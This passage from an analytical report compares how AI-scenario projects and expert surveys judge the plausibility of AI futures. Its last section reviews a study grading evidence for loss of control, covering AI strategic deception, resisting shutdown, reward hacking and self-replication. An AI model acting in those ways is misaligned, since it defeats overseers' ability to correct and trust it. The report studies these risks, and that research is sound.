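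The method gives each pair only a yes or a no, so a scenario with ten slightly doubtful pairs can pass while another fails on a single bad one. Checking pairs also misses problems that arise only among three or more factors. With few factors, it can take more work than checking every combination. Five factors with two states each have 40 pairs but only 32 combinations, while nine factors have 144 pairs and 512 combinations. The method's main merit is that it produces a list of reasons, which other people can dispute if the project publishes it.

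### GO-Science: 32 combinations, then 13, then five

The scenarios in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) date from 2023, when officials wanted them for the AI Safety Summit that November. The report came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in workshops and reviews. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: how capable AI is, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and the geopolitical context.

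The GO-Science team wrote two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030 for each of the five factors. This was the first judgement of plausibility, made before the team combined outcomes into scenarios. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond only when asked, and the high extreme was an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. The range therefore excluded a complete halt in progress. GO-Science concedes that two outcomes per factor is unrealistic, but it needed the simplification to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

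The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13 of the 32. GO-Science doesn't list the failed pairs in its methodology chapter, so readers can't check these judgements. There may have been very few of them. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, and ruling out four can be enough to remove 19 and leave exactly 13. This happens, for instance, if the five factors are arranged in a row and no two neighbours can both take their upper extreme.

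Experts voted to cut the 13 combinations to five, choosing scenarios that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful. The eight they dropped had already passed the plausibility test, so a future's absence from the set doesn't mean GO-Science thought it implausible. The team also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, while stressing that such a future is not implausible.

GO-Science calls a scenario plausible if the experts it spoke to "generally felt" that it could happen. That is a low bar, and "generally" allows for an unknown number of dissenters. All five scenarios leave out new action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. Yet GO-Science writes that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so each scenario is plausible only under a condition that GO-Science expects to be false. This is defensible in a tool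 for testing policies, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to where the UK is heading.

GO-Science also had the research company Thinks ask 32 members of the public about the finished scenarios, and they judged the plausibility of each one separately. They regarded *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, in which companies automate many jobs with narrow systems, as inevitable. They found *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which developers release powerful open-source models, largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting to happen. They found *AI "Wild West"*, with many competing systems and a rise in malicious tools, somewhat plausible if the government regulated badly. They disagreed about *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, which has the most general AI of the five, and about *AI Disappoints*. On the latter, some remembered earlier waves of hype that came to nothing, while others expected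 society to keep pushing for the next big thing.

These verdicts come close to a graded score, but GO-Science reports them only in words. "Inevitable" clearly ranks above "somewhat plausible", but readers can't tell whether the group split evenly on the two contested scenarios or only one or two people doubted each. "Inevitable" is also a claim about likelihood, which fits the finding by Derbyshire and colleagues that people understand "plausible" and "probable" similarly.

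### What GO-Science changed in 2026

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026 and states that it used the same methodology. The set now has six uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from AI adoption, and each has a scale from 1 to 5 instead of two extremes. These numbers describe the world in the scenario, not how plausible it is. For example, *Slow Burn*, in which AI causes less disruption than people expected, gets a 1 for capability and a 4 for security.

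Six factors with five levels each give 15,625 possible combinations, or 64 if only the extreme levels are used. GO-Science describes eliminating implausible combinations and holding an expert vote in the 2023 project, but does not report repeating either step. The team later rewrote all the scenarios using new evidence, then put them through expert workshops and peer review. It also added a scenario with new themes, *Augmented Growth*, in which AI brings an economic boom and people keep a role in most tasks. The stated reason for adding it was to balance risks and opportunities, not that the evidence for such a future had improved.

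When a project doesn't publish a filter, its assumptions can exclude futures less visibly. GO-Science lists as a limitation of its 2026 set that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. It adds that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access, the law or organisational culture held people back. The set omits this combination even though GO-Science considers it possible. A cross-consistency assessment would have required someone to judge whether high capability and low adoption were compatible.

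GO-Science put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the new report. GO-Science presents scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this uncertainty. That is a stronger reason to distrust precise numbers than to withhold any opinion on whether, say, *Take-Off* is about as likely as *Slow Burn*, since officials with a limited budget will have to form one anyway.

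### Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations and four exclusions

The Centre for Future Generations, which worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, describes its filter in more detail. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. "Automated AI research", for example, means AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. "Rivalry" means the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other.

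One factor the team discarded was a sudden takeoff, which it defined as a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team thought this came too early in the chain of causes and would matter mostly by raising the chance that AI systems end up with the wrong goals. The grid therefore records whether AI can automate research but not how fast the takeoff is.

Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of states and discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

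| Excluded combination | The team's reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry without automated research | AI would probably not become a national security priority | Plausibility |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a treaty | Both cannot be true | Consistency |
| Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | Relevance |
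| No reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals, and no automated research | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | Relevance |

Only the exclusion of rivalry without automated research is clearly based on plausibility, and the team expresses that judgement as one of likelihood, saying AI would "likely not escalate" as a priority. The team says it left out a scenario in which open-weight models prove harmless "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and it wanted to limit the number of scenarios. Someone who read only the finished stories might well conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

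Together, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team would have kept 42 more if it had allowed rivalry without automated research, or 70 more if it had instead allowed open-weight models without misuse.

The exclusion about the front-runner doesn't follow logically from the team's definitions. A front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. The US lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Read literally, both definitions are met when a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone. The exclusion would therefore rule out a dominant Chinese company in any world without a treaty, which is a substantial claim about geopolitics. The notation for open-weight models also contains a mistake. It excludes such models where guardrails against misuse fail, but the team wanted to keep those futures. Rerunning the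 filter from the notation would produce a different set.

Most of the narrowing came later. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. For each cluster, they asked whether changing another factor would matter for decisions, and merged the variants if it wouldn't. They wanted no more than about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming readers. If the four exclusions were the only ones, the team stopped treating about 200 combinations separately at this stage, based on their usefulness.

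The team then asked about 20 experts to comment on the drafts, mostly in the autumn of 2024. The experts came from universities, civil society and government, and the team left out people with direct ties to industry. Some of the questions were specifically about plausibility. The Centre for Future Generations describes how one disagreement changed the scenarios. The draft of *Arms Race* assumed that competition between states would lead to acute conflict. Feedback suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the team wrote both endings. This is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement when both sides have good arguments, but the Centre publishes no tally of the answers, so readers can't tell how many experts preferred the cautious ending.

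The five scenarios published in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, each with two endings. They are presented along two axes, fast or gradual progress and one dominant developer or several. The team had chosen morphological analysis because it could handle more than two axes, so readers see a much simpler structure than the one that produced the stories. The team says it chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought.

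They considered giving likelihoods and decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions that lead to it. But their appendix gives each scenario yearly scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does AI research tasks, and these can be compared with forecasts. *Take-off*, the fastest and most dramatic of the five scenarios, has a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus. At least on this measure, its first year matched what forecasters expected.

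### OECD: four speeds that nobody could rule out

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, presents four scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. It doesn't build them from a grid of combinations. In *Progress Stalls*, the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. In *Progress Accelerates*, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues* fall between these two. Each scenario has variants with uneven abilities, such as an AI that solves hard problems but can't retain what it learns.

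According to the minutes of a March 2025 meeting of its expert group, the OECD (2025) originally planned to collect evidence for and against the plausibility of each scenario and then assess their relative likelihood. Several experts objected that the scenarios differed little except in capability, although the degree of alignment, the number of leading developers and the form of governance could also make AI futures look very different. Others wanted few variables so that the scenarios would stay rigorous and comparable. Participants proposed starting with capabilities and adding the wider context later. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the authors had also dropped the likelihood assessment because they found it too difficult under so much uncertainty.

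To make the scenarios concrete, the authors extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For software engineering in mid-2030, the lengths are:

- 4 hours if progress stalls, assuming a plateau at double the length when the authors wrote
- 2 days if it slows, with each doubling taking 30% longer
- 24 days if it continues at the same pace
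- more than a month if it accelerates, with each doubling 10% faster than the last.

They also give reasons for and against each scenario's plausibility, more systematically than either of the other projects. For example, AI has already improved some of the algorithms that developers use to build AI, which is a reason to expect acceleration. A reason to doubt it is a controlled trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, though other trials found gains. This approach is close to the "sufficient plausibility" that Wiek and colleagues asked for, because readers can inspect the evidence and disagree with the verdict.

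In a one-page chapter called "Which futures are plausible?", Hobbs and colleagues judge every scenario plausible because the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a future. As with Dempster–Shafer plausibility, more futures count as plausible when less is known.

*Progress Stalls* shows how easy the test is to pass. It gives five main reasons for a stall, all of them things that may happen, such as developers hitting limits on data and computing power or failing to find new algorithms. It also says that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030 and that further scaling is likely to bring at least small gains. By its own account, then, improvement is likely, and the stall passes because nobody can exclude it. The stall did not stay plausible for long. The scenario uses information up to October 2025,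 and GO-Science reports that by February 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had measured a task length of about 12 hours, three times what the scenario allows for 2030.

The paper also cites experts in support of the verdict, but none of the eight interview questions listed in its annex asks directly whether a given scenario is plausible. The nine interviewees, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, said what they were most uncertain about, what peak performance they expected by 2030, what evidence pointed either way, and when AI might surpass people at most tasks. The scenarios were revised after a larger OECD expert group reviewed them.

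The interviewees expected performance in line with *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*. Some thought acceleration or even superintelligence was plausible by 2030, others doubted that AI would reach human level for decades, and some considered a stall plausible. Hobbs and colleagues report that all nine interviewees accepted a wide range of scenarios, but they give no counts, so "some" could mean two people or seven. The answers still contain a rough ranking by likelihood, with the two middle scenarios ahead of the two outer ones. A policymaker who gave all four equal weight because they are all "plausible" would ignore this ranking.

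The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* also calls its three projections of AI progress plausible, but in August 2026 it put the probability of a plateau over the following 36 months at 5%. The OECD could have added a similar estimate.

### Judges and disagreements compared

| Project | What people judged for plausibility | Who judged | What the project published about disagreement |
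|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Extremes of each factor, then combinations | The team, with expert input | Experts "generally" agreed; the public's views in words |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Ends of each scale, then finished stories | The team, expert workshops and peer reviewers | No breakdown of views on plausibility |
| Centre for Future Generations | Pairs and triplets, then draft stories | The team and about 20 experts | No tally; one disagreement became two endings |
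| Hobbs and colleagues | Whole scenarios | The authors, after nine interviews and a group review | The range of views in words, without counts |

None of these projects published a plausibility score, although other researchers have had experts rate similar factors numerically. The projects had access to experts who could have helped readers compare the finished scenarios. For example, the Centre for Future Generations could have asked its 20 or so reviewers to rate each draft from 1 to 5. This would have taken a few minutes, and the spread of ratings would have shown which scenarios the reviewers disagreed about.

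The sets resemble one another, and each includes a future in which AI progress slows and one in which it speeds up sharply. Their agreement supports that range less than it would if the projects had been independent. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper, had earlier given feedback on the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre took the publication of GO-Science's first set as a sign that its own method was right. The UK's AI Security Institute helped GO-Science with the 2026 update, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees.

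The clearest disagreement is between two scenario sets published four months apart. In GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues accepted a future in which AI in 2030 is hardly better than in 2025. Both describe their range as plausible, and a policymaker who read only one would not learn that experts disagree about the lower end of the plausible range.

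## How have experts scored AI timelines and takeoff speeds?

Unlike those projects, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) published numerical scores in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, though for separate parts of scenarios, such as a fast takeoff or a late arrival of human-level AI, rather than for whole scenarios. The data are from 2022 and are outdated as a view of the future, but the method is still worth examining because no later survey of experts seems to have asked so directly how plausible different AI futures are.

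### Fourteen dimensions, scored one condition at a time

Kilian and colleagues divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, date of arrival, type of developer and strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. They report 47 conditions in total, but their table of scores lists 46, which is consistent with their count of 15,116,544 possible combinations.

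Seventy-nine people scored how likely each condition was, and 42 scored its impact. The researchers looked for respondents at universities, risk institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and also on forums about AI alignment, so some had only basic knowledge of the subject. Many experts found impact hard to judge with confidence, which may explain the lower number. The researchers told respondents to judge each condition independently of the others. These are the average scores for takeoff and timelines:

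| Condition | Meaning in the survey | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Decades or longer, perhaps with a slump in AI research | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Moderate takeoff | Months to under ten years, faster than society expected | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Competitive takeoff | As long as a moderate one, but governments and companies expect it and compete | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast takeoff | Minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
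| Arrival in under 20 years | AI can do most human cognitive tasks by about 2040 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Arrival in 20 to 40 years | The same ability, by about 2070 at the latest | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arrival in over 40 years | The same ability, later still | 0.43 | 0.34 |

A high impact score means harm to stability, safety or security, which is why international cooperation gets only 0.13.

In this survey, a takeoff counts as fast only if AI surpasses human ability within days, so the score of 0.45 applies only to that scenario. A takeoff of six months, which many forecasters would call fast, counts as moderate or competitive.

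The dates in the table are only approximate. The middle band runs from 2040 to 2070 on the online form, from 2035 to 2070 in the published definitions and from 2042 to 2062 in the finished scenarios. The form for impact uses different bands, 20 to 50 years and over 50 years, so the impact and likelihood scores in the last two rows may not refer to the same dates.

### "Likelihood (plausibility)"

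The four takeoff scores add up to 1.88 and the three timeline scores to 1.51, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Kilian and colleagues still report the timeline scores as 66, 43 and 42 percent, and in one caption they describe the highest as "almost 70 percent probability".

The confusion between plausibility and probability started with the form. The researchers headed it "Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter", asked for the "likelihood (plausibility)" of each condition, and added that the project was "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics". But the answer options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", each stood for a range of percentages. The form also gave two different sets of ranges, with "very likely" meaning 80% to 95% in the introduction and 91% to 100% just above the questions. A condition judged 85% likely would therefore be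 "very likely" by the first set and "likely" by the second.

Respondents who followed the word "plausibility" could tick "likely" for several takeoff speeds, while those who followed the percentages had to divide 100% among the four. The average mixes the two kinds of answer, and nobody can separate them. If respondents treated plausibility and probability alike, as participants did in the coronavirus experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, most of them were trying to give probabilities, and the totals show that they did it badly. The scale also gave respondents no way to express the ordinary opinion that a fast takeoff is plausible but has only about a 10% chance.

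The totals contain little information, because a respondent who ticked "even chance" in every row would produce similar totals, about 2.0 for takeoff and 1.5 for timelines. The average of all 46 likelihood scores is 0.54.

The order of the scores is more useful. Respondents ranked the two middle speeds highest, followed by a fast takeoff and then a slow one. They clearly favoured arrival in 20 to 40 years, but the 0.01 difference between the other two bands is far too small to be meaningful with 79 respondents. However, even the order depends on the researchers' instruction to assume that AI can reach "radically transformative abilities this century" and improve itself. That assumption counts against a slow takeoff, so its score of 0.33 may partly reflect the instruction.

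Kilian and colleagues had expected fast takeoff to score higher than 0.45. They interpreted that score, together with a 0.38 for development by a single laboratory or government, as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard argument for AI risk, in which one system rapidly improves itself. A score in the "even chance" band is weak evidence for that conclusion. They would also have needed earlier scores on the same scale to show that scores had fallen.

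Rescaling the scores doesn't give reliable percentages either, because the form split the middle speeds into two rows. Dividing each takeoff score by 1.88 gives 24% for fast takeoff and 59% for the two middle conditions combined. With a single middle condition scored at 0.55, the figures would be 34% and 41%.

### From pairs of scores to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues built scenarios using a version of morphological analysis in which they paired conditions and gave each pair the average of its two scores. For example, AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53.

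Averaging the scores of a scenario's parts breaks the conjunction rule, under which a combination of claims can't be more probable than any one of them. A fast takeoff scores 0.45 by itself, but a fast takeoff that begins in the United States or Europe averages about 0.62, because the location scored 0.78.

The averages also don't reflect whether two conditions are compatible. "Low capability" means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, which rules out a fast takeoff, yet the two together score 0.36, more than a slow takeoff scores alone. A fast takeoff scores about 0.44 whether it comes within 20 years or after more than 40, although fast takeoff and late arrival had a strong negative correlation in the study.

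The researchers report keeping 1,120 pairs after a cross-consistency assessment, which should have removed the impossible ones. But the 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across dimensions, and the survey's three extra questions on unusual forms of superintelligence bring the total to 1,119. The assessment therefore seems to have removed pairs of rival conditions within a dimension, such as fast and slow takeoff, and little or nothing else.

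The researchers then sorted the pairs into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups points with similar values. The user chooses the number of groups. Two pairs end up together because their scores are alike, which is no reason to think that their conditions would occur in the same world. From the groups the researchers assembled four stories:

- *Balancing Act*: a slow takeoff, with advanced AI arriving after about 2062
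- *Accelerating Change*: a competitive takeoff among several blocs, led by large companies
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: advanced AI that emerges from many connected systems
- *Emergence*: a fast takeoff outside the West before 2042, during an arms race.

The respondents scored individual conditions rather than whole scenarios, but Kilian and colleagues describe the *Emergence* scenario as "somewhat unlikely", which means 20% to 40% in the survey form's introduction. The scenario's central conditions are a fast takeoff (0.45), a single developer (0.38) and arrival within 20 years (0.42). If these scores were probabilities, the chance of all three together would be about 7% if the conditions were independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 38% depending on how they are linked. The survey did not ask how the conditions are linked, so its scores cannot support the label.

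### Correlations near 0.99

Kilian and colleagues also averaged the scores for the conditions within each dimension and calculated the correlations between dimensions. They report a correlation of 0.994 between the two dimensions that concern risk, and 0.993 between timeline and type of developer. They treat such figures as evidence of how different aspects of AI's development are related.

An average over rival conditions can't support that conclusion. Suppose one respondent is confident of an early arrival and gives the three timeline bands 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while another expects a late one and gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have a timeline average of 0.5. If everyone had given probabilities that sum to one, every timeline average would have been exactly one third, with no variation to correlate. The averages differ only because some respondents tick the higher labels more readily than others.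 People who do so for timelines probably also do so for developers, which would produce a positive correlation that has nothing to do with AI.

Even that habit is unlikely to be consistent enough to produce a correlation of 0.99 across 79 people, each ticking a few coarse labels. Correlations this high are more typical of very few data points, and the researchers' description doesn't make clear how many they used. With three points, random numbers give a correlation above 0.99 or below -0.99 about 9% of the time. Fourteen dimensions form 91 pairs, so chance alone would then produce about eight correlations this strong.

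The correlations between single conditions make more sense, because a high score for "over 40 years" at least has a definite meaning. They can show which opinions tend to go together. Kilian and colleagues also suggest that a change in one condition could influence another, but survey answers are not evidence of that.

### 23% of what?

Later surveys have mostly asked for probabilities, or for something easily mistaken for them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first forecasts, from 339 experts. The institute also puts the panel's questions to superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and to the general public.

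One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Moderate progress lies in between. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a "23% chance" and slow progress 28%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure for rapid progress as the experts' odds.

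But Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had been answering a different question. The institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Their answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares. A candidate whom a pollster predicts will win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

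*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, separates three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The institute asked about the share, summarised that question in a footnote as one about the most common choice, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress.

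The answers can differ a great deal. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The answer to the second question is then 36%. For the third, the expert has to estimate how the votes would divide in each case and take a weighted average, because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. The calculation also works backwards, from an answer of 23% to the belief behind it:

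| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

So the 23% could come from experts who think rapid progress is very unlikely or from experts who think it is nearly as likely as not. Probably few panelists did this arithmetic, too. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and did not repeat at the end what panelists had to estimate. David Mathers, a panelist and superforecaster, admitted in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had misread the question. titotal concluded that nobody can now be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

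### The institute's reply

The institute accepted the point about wording. By early December 2025 it had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It also corrected the launch post. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording for both figures when summarising the results that month.

The institute defended the question itself. People in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote by the panel gives the institute a result it can use to score its forecasters and reward the accurate ones. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the question can draw useful information even from a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person still has to predict what the others will say. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report,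 which has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

The need for a score justifies asking about the panel's vote, but not leaving out the simpler question of how likely each scenario is. titotal suggested asking that question first, to show what experts believe, and then asking how likely the panel is to choose each scenario, to get an answer that can be scored. This would lengthen the survey slightly but avoid most of the problems with asking only about the vote.

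Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress, including household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panelists had no option for a future in which AI stalls. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers this case, since a stall would be closest to the slow scenario. This is logically correct. Detailed stories almost never come true exactly, but every future is closest to one of them, so experts can reasonably divide 100% among them. However, this puts a complete stall in the same category as a world with robot housekeepers.

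Bouchard worried more about psychology. If the slowest future on offer has robots that load dishwashers, readers may take that as a normal amount of progress and shift their answers upwards. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted this because the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so they apparently didn't find it too demanding. But the figure would also be low if the framing had shifted their answers. Only giving other panelists a second version of the question could settle this. Wording can have large effects. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events for comparison. The report treated this as a special difficulty with very small probabilities, though the institute is testing for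 framing effects in LEAP too.

### Timelines in the 2026 waves

The panel's most recent timelines come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter standard, top human performance.

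The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This question has the same form as titotal's second question, and its answers are probabilities. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 estimate is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

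Two later waves produced no new timelines and used the scenarios only as conditions for other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, used the scenarios to forecast possible benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

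Experts can answer such questions without deciding how plausible rapid progress is, but a policymaker needs that judgment to estimate the overall risk. If every other future is counted as slow, the 2050 catastrophe risk is 1.2% when rapid progress has a 5% chance and 2.6% when it has a 40% chance. Both chances are compatible with the panel's 23%.

None of these questions measures takeoff directly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the institute, came closer by asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would speed up threefold. A threefold speedup is a clear, quantified event, but the sample was tiny.

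The panel's dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress than the panel does. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Their milestone is narrower than LEAP's AGI, which has to cover every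 non-physical occupation, so both forecasts could be right, but only if more than two decades passed between the automation of AI research and AGI. Anyone who expects the first step in 2027 would consider that a very slow takeoff.

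## Can evidence from tests of AI systems be turned into a plausibility grade?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) gathered published tests of AI systems, judged how good each test was, and derived a plausibility grade from those judgements. They did not ask anyone how plausible a scenario seemed. A survey of that kind shows what experts believe but not how good their evidence is.

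Their scenario is loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They consider only the version in which the system actively resists oversight, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal. They cite Glette-Iversen and colleagues' definition of plausibility, which combines likelihood with the strength of the knowledge behind it, but leave out likelihood because exact probabilities would be hard to justify. This leaves the quality of the evidence and whether it supports or counts against the scenario.

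### From marks to grades

Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from earlier writing on how loss of control could happen. These are properties that an AI system might need for that to happen, such as the ability to deceive people or copy itself. They chose 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested for these properties, partly for their influence on the AI safety debate. Some studies covered more than one property, so they had 25 pairs of study and property to assess.

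Three of the authors marked each pair separately on three kinds of validity. These come from a framework for judging claims about AI by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*:

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A test of deception has little of it if the model may simply have been following instructions.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the property. Stanford HAI, a university institute, gives the example of olympiad problems, which cover only part of what expert mathematical reasoning involves.
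- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the test, with other models and in real use.

The possible marks were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. The raters also reviewed lists of possible flaws that AI models had drawn up, though the models gave no marks. The three agreed marks then determine the study's label:

| Marks for the study | If it found the property | If it found against the property |
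|---|---|---|
| At least one "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", at least two "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

A property gets a "highly" grade if at least one study has that label and no study with a weak or strong label points the other way. It gets a "weakly" grade if its best studies have that label and mostly agree. It gets a "speculative" grade if all its studies are speculative, or if its studies are split about evenly between the two sides.

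Two METR studies of how long a task AI systems can complete received different grades because of a single mark. Both count as evidence for agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals independently. For the March 2025 study, all three raters marked content and external validity "caution". On construct validity, one rater chose "insufficient" and the other two chose "caution", so the majority mark was "caution" and the study was graded weakly plausible. A July 2025 follow-up received the same marks, except that the third rater chose "insufficient" instead of "caution" for construct validity. That made "insufficient" the majority mark, and the follow-up was graded speculative.

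Uuk and colleagues' explanation for the difference is puzzling. They credit the March study with covering multiple domains, but judging by the titles, that study is about software tasks and the July one compares domains. Breadth would also normally count towards content validity, on which the two studies received identical marks.

### Six weakly plausible properties

| Property | Meaning | Studies for | Studies against | Grade |
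|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals independently | 2 weakly plausible, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 weakly plausible | 1 weakly implausible | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 weakly plausible | None | Weakly plausible |
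| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 weakly plausible | None | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 weakly plausible | None | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 weakly plausible | None | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 2 weakly plausible, 1 speculative | 2 weakly implausible, 1 highly implausible | Weakly implausible |
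| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 4 weakly plausible, 2 speculative | 1 weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues warn that "weakly plausible" means the supporting evidence has serious limitations, "not that the risk is unlikely". The grades are low mainly because the tests had flaws. Twenty of the 25 pairs pointed towards the property, although choosing influential studies probably favoured striking positive results.

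The warning is necessary because most readers will take "weakly plausible" to mean "hard to believe". Under this method, a claim that is almost certainly true but that nobody has tested well gets the same grade as a far-fetched one. "Weak evidence for" would be a clearer label.

### Does the rule work?

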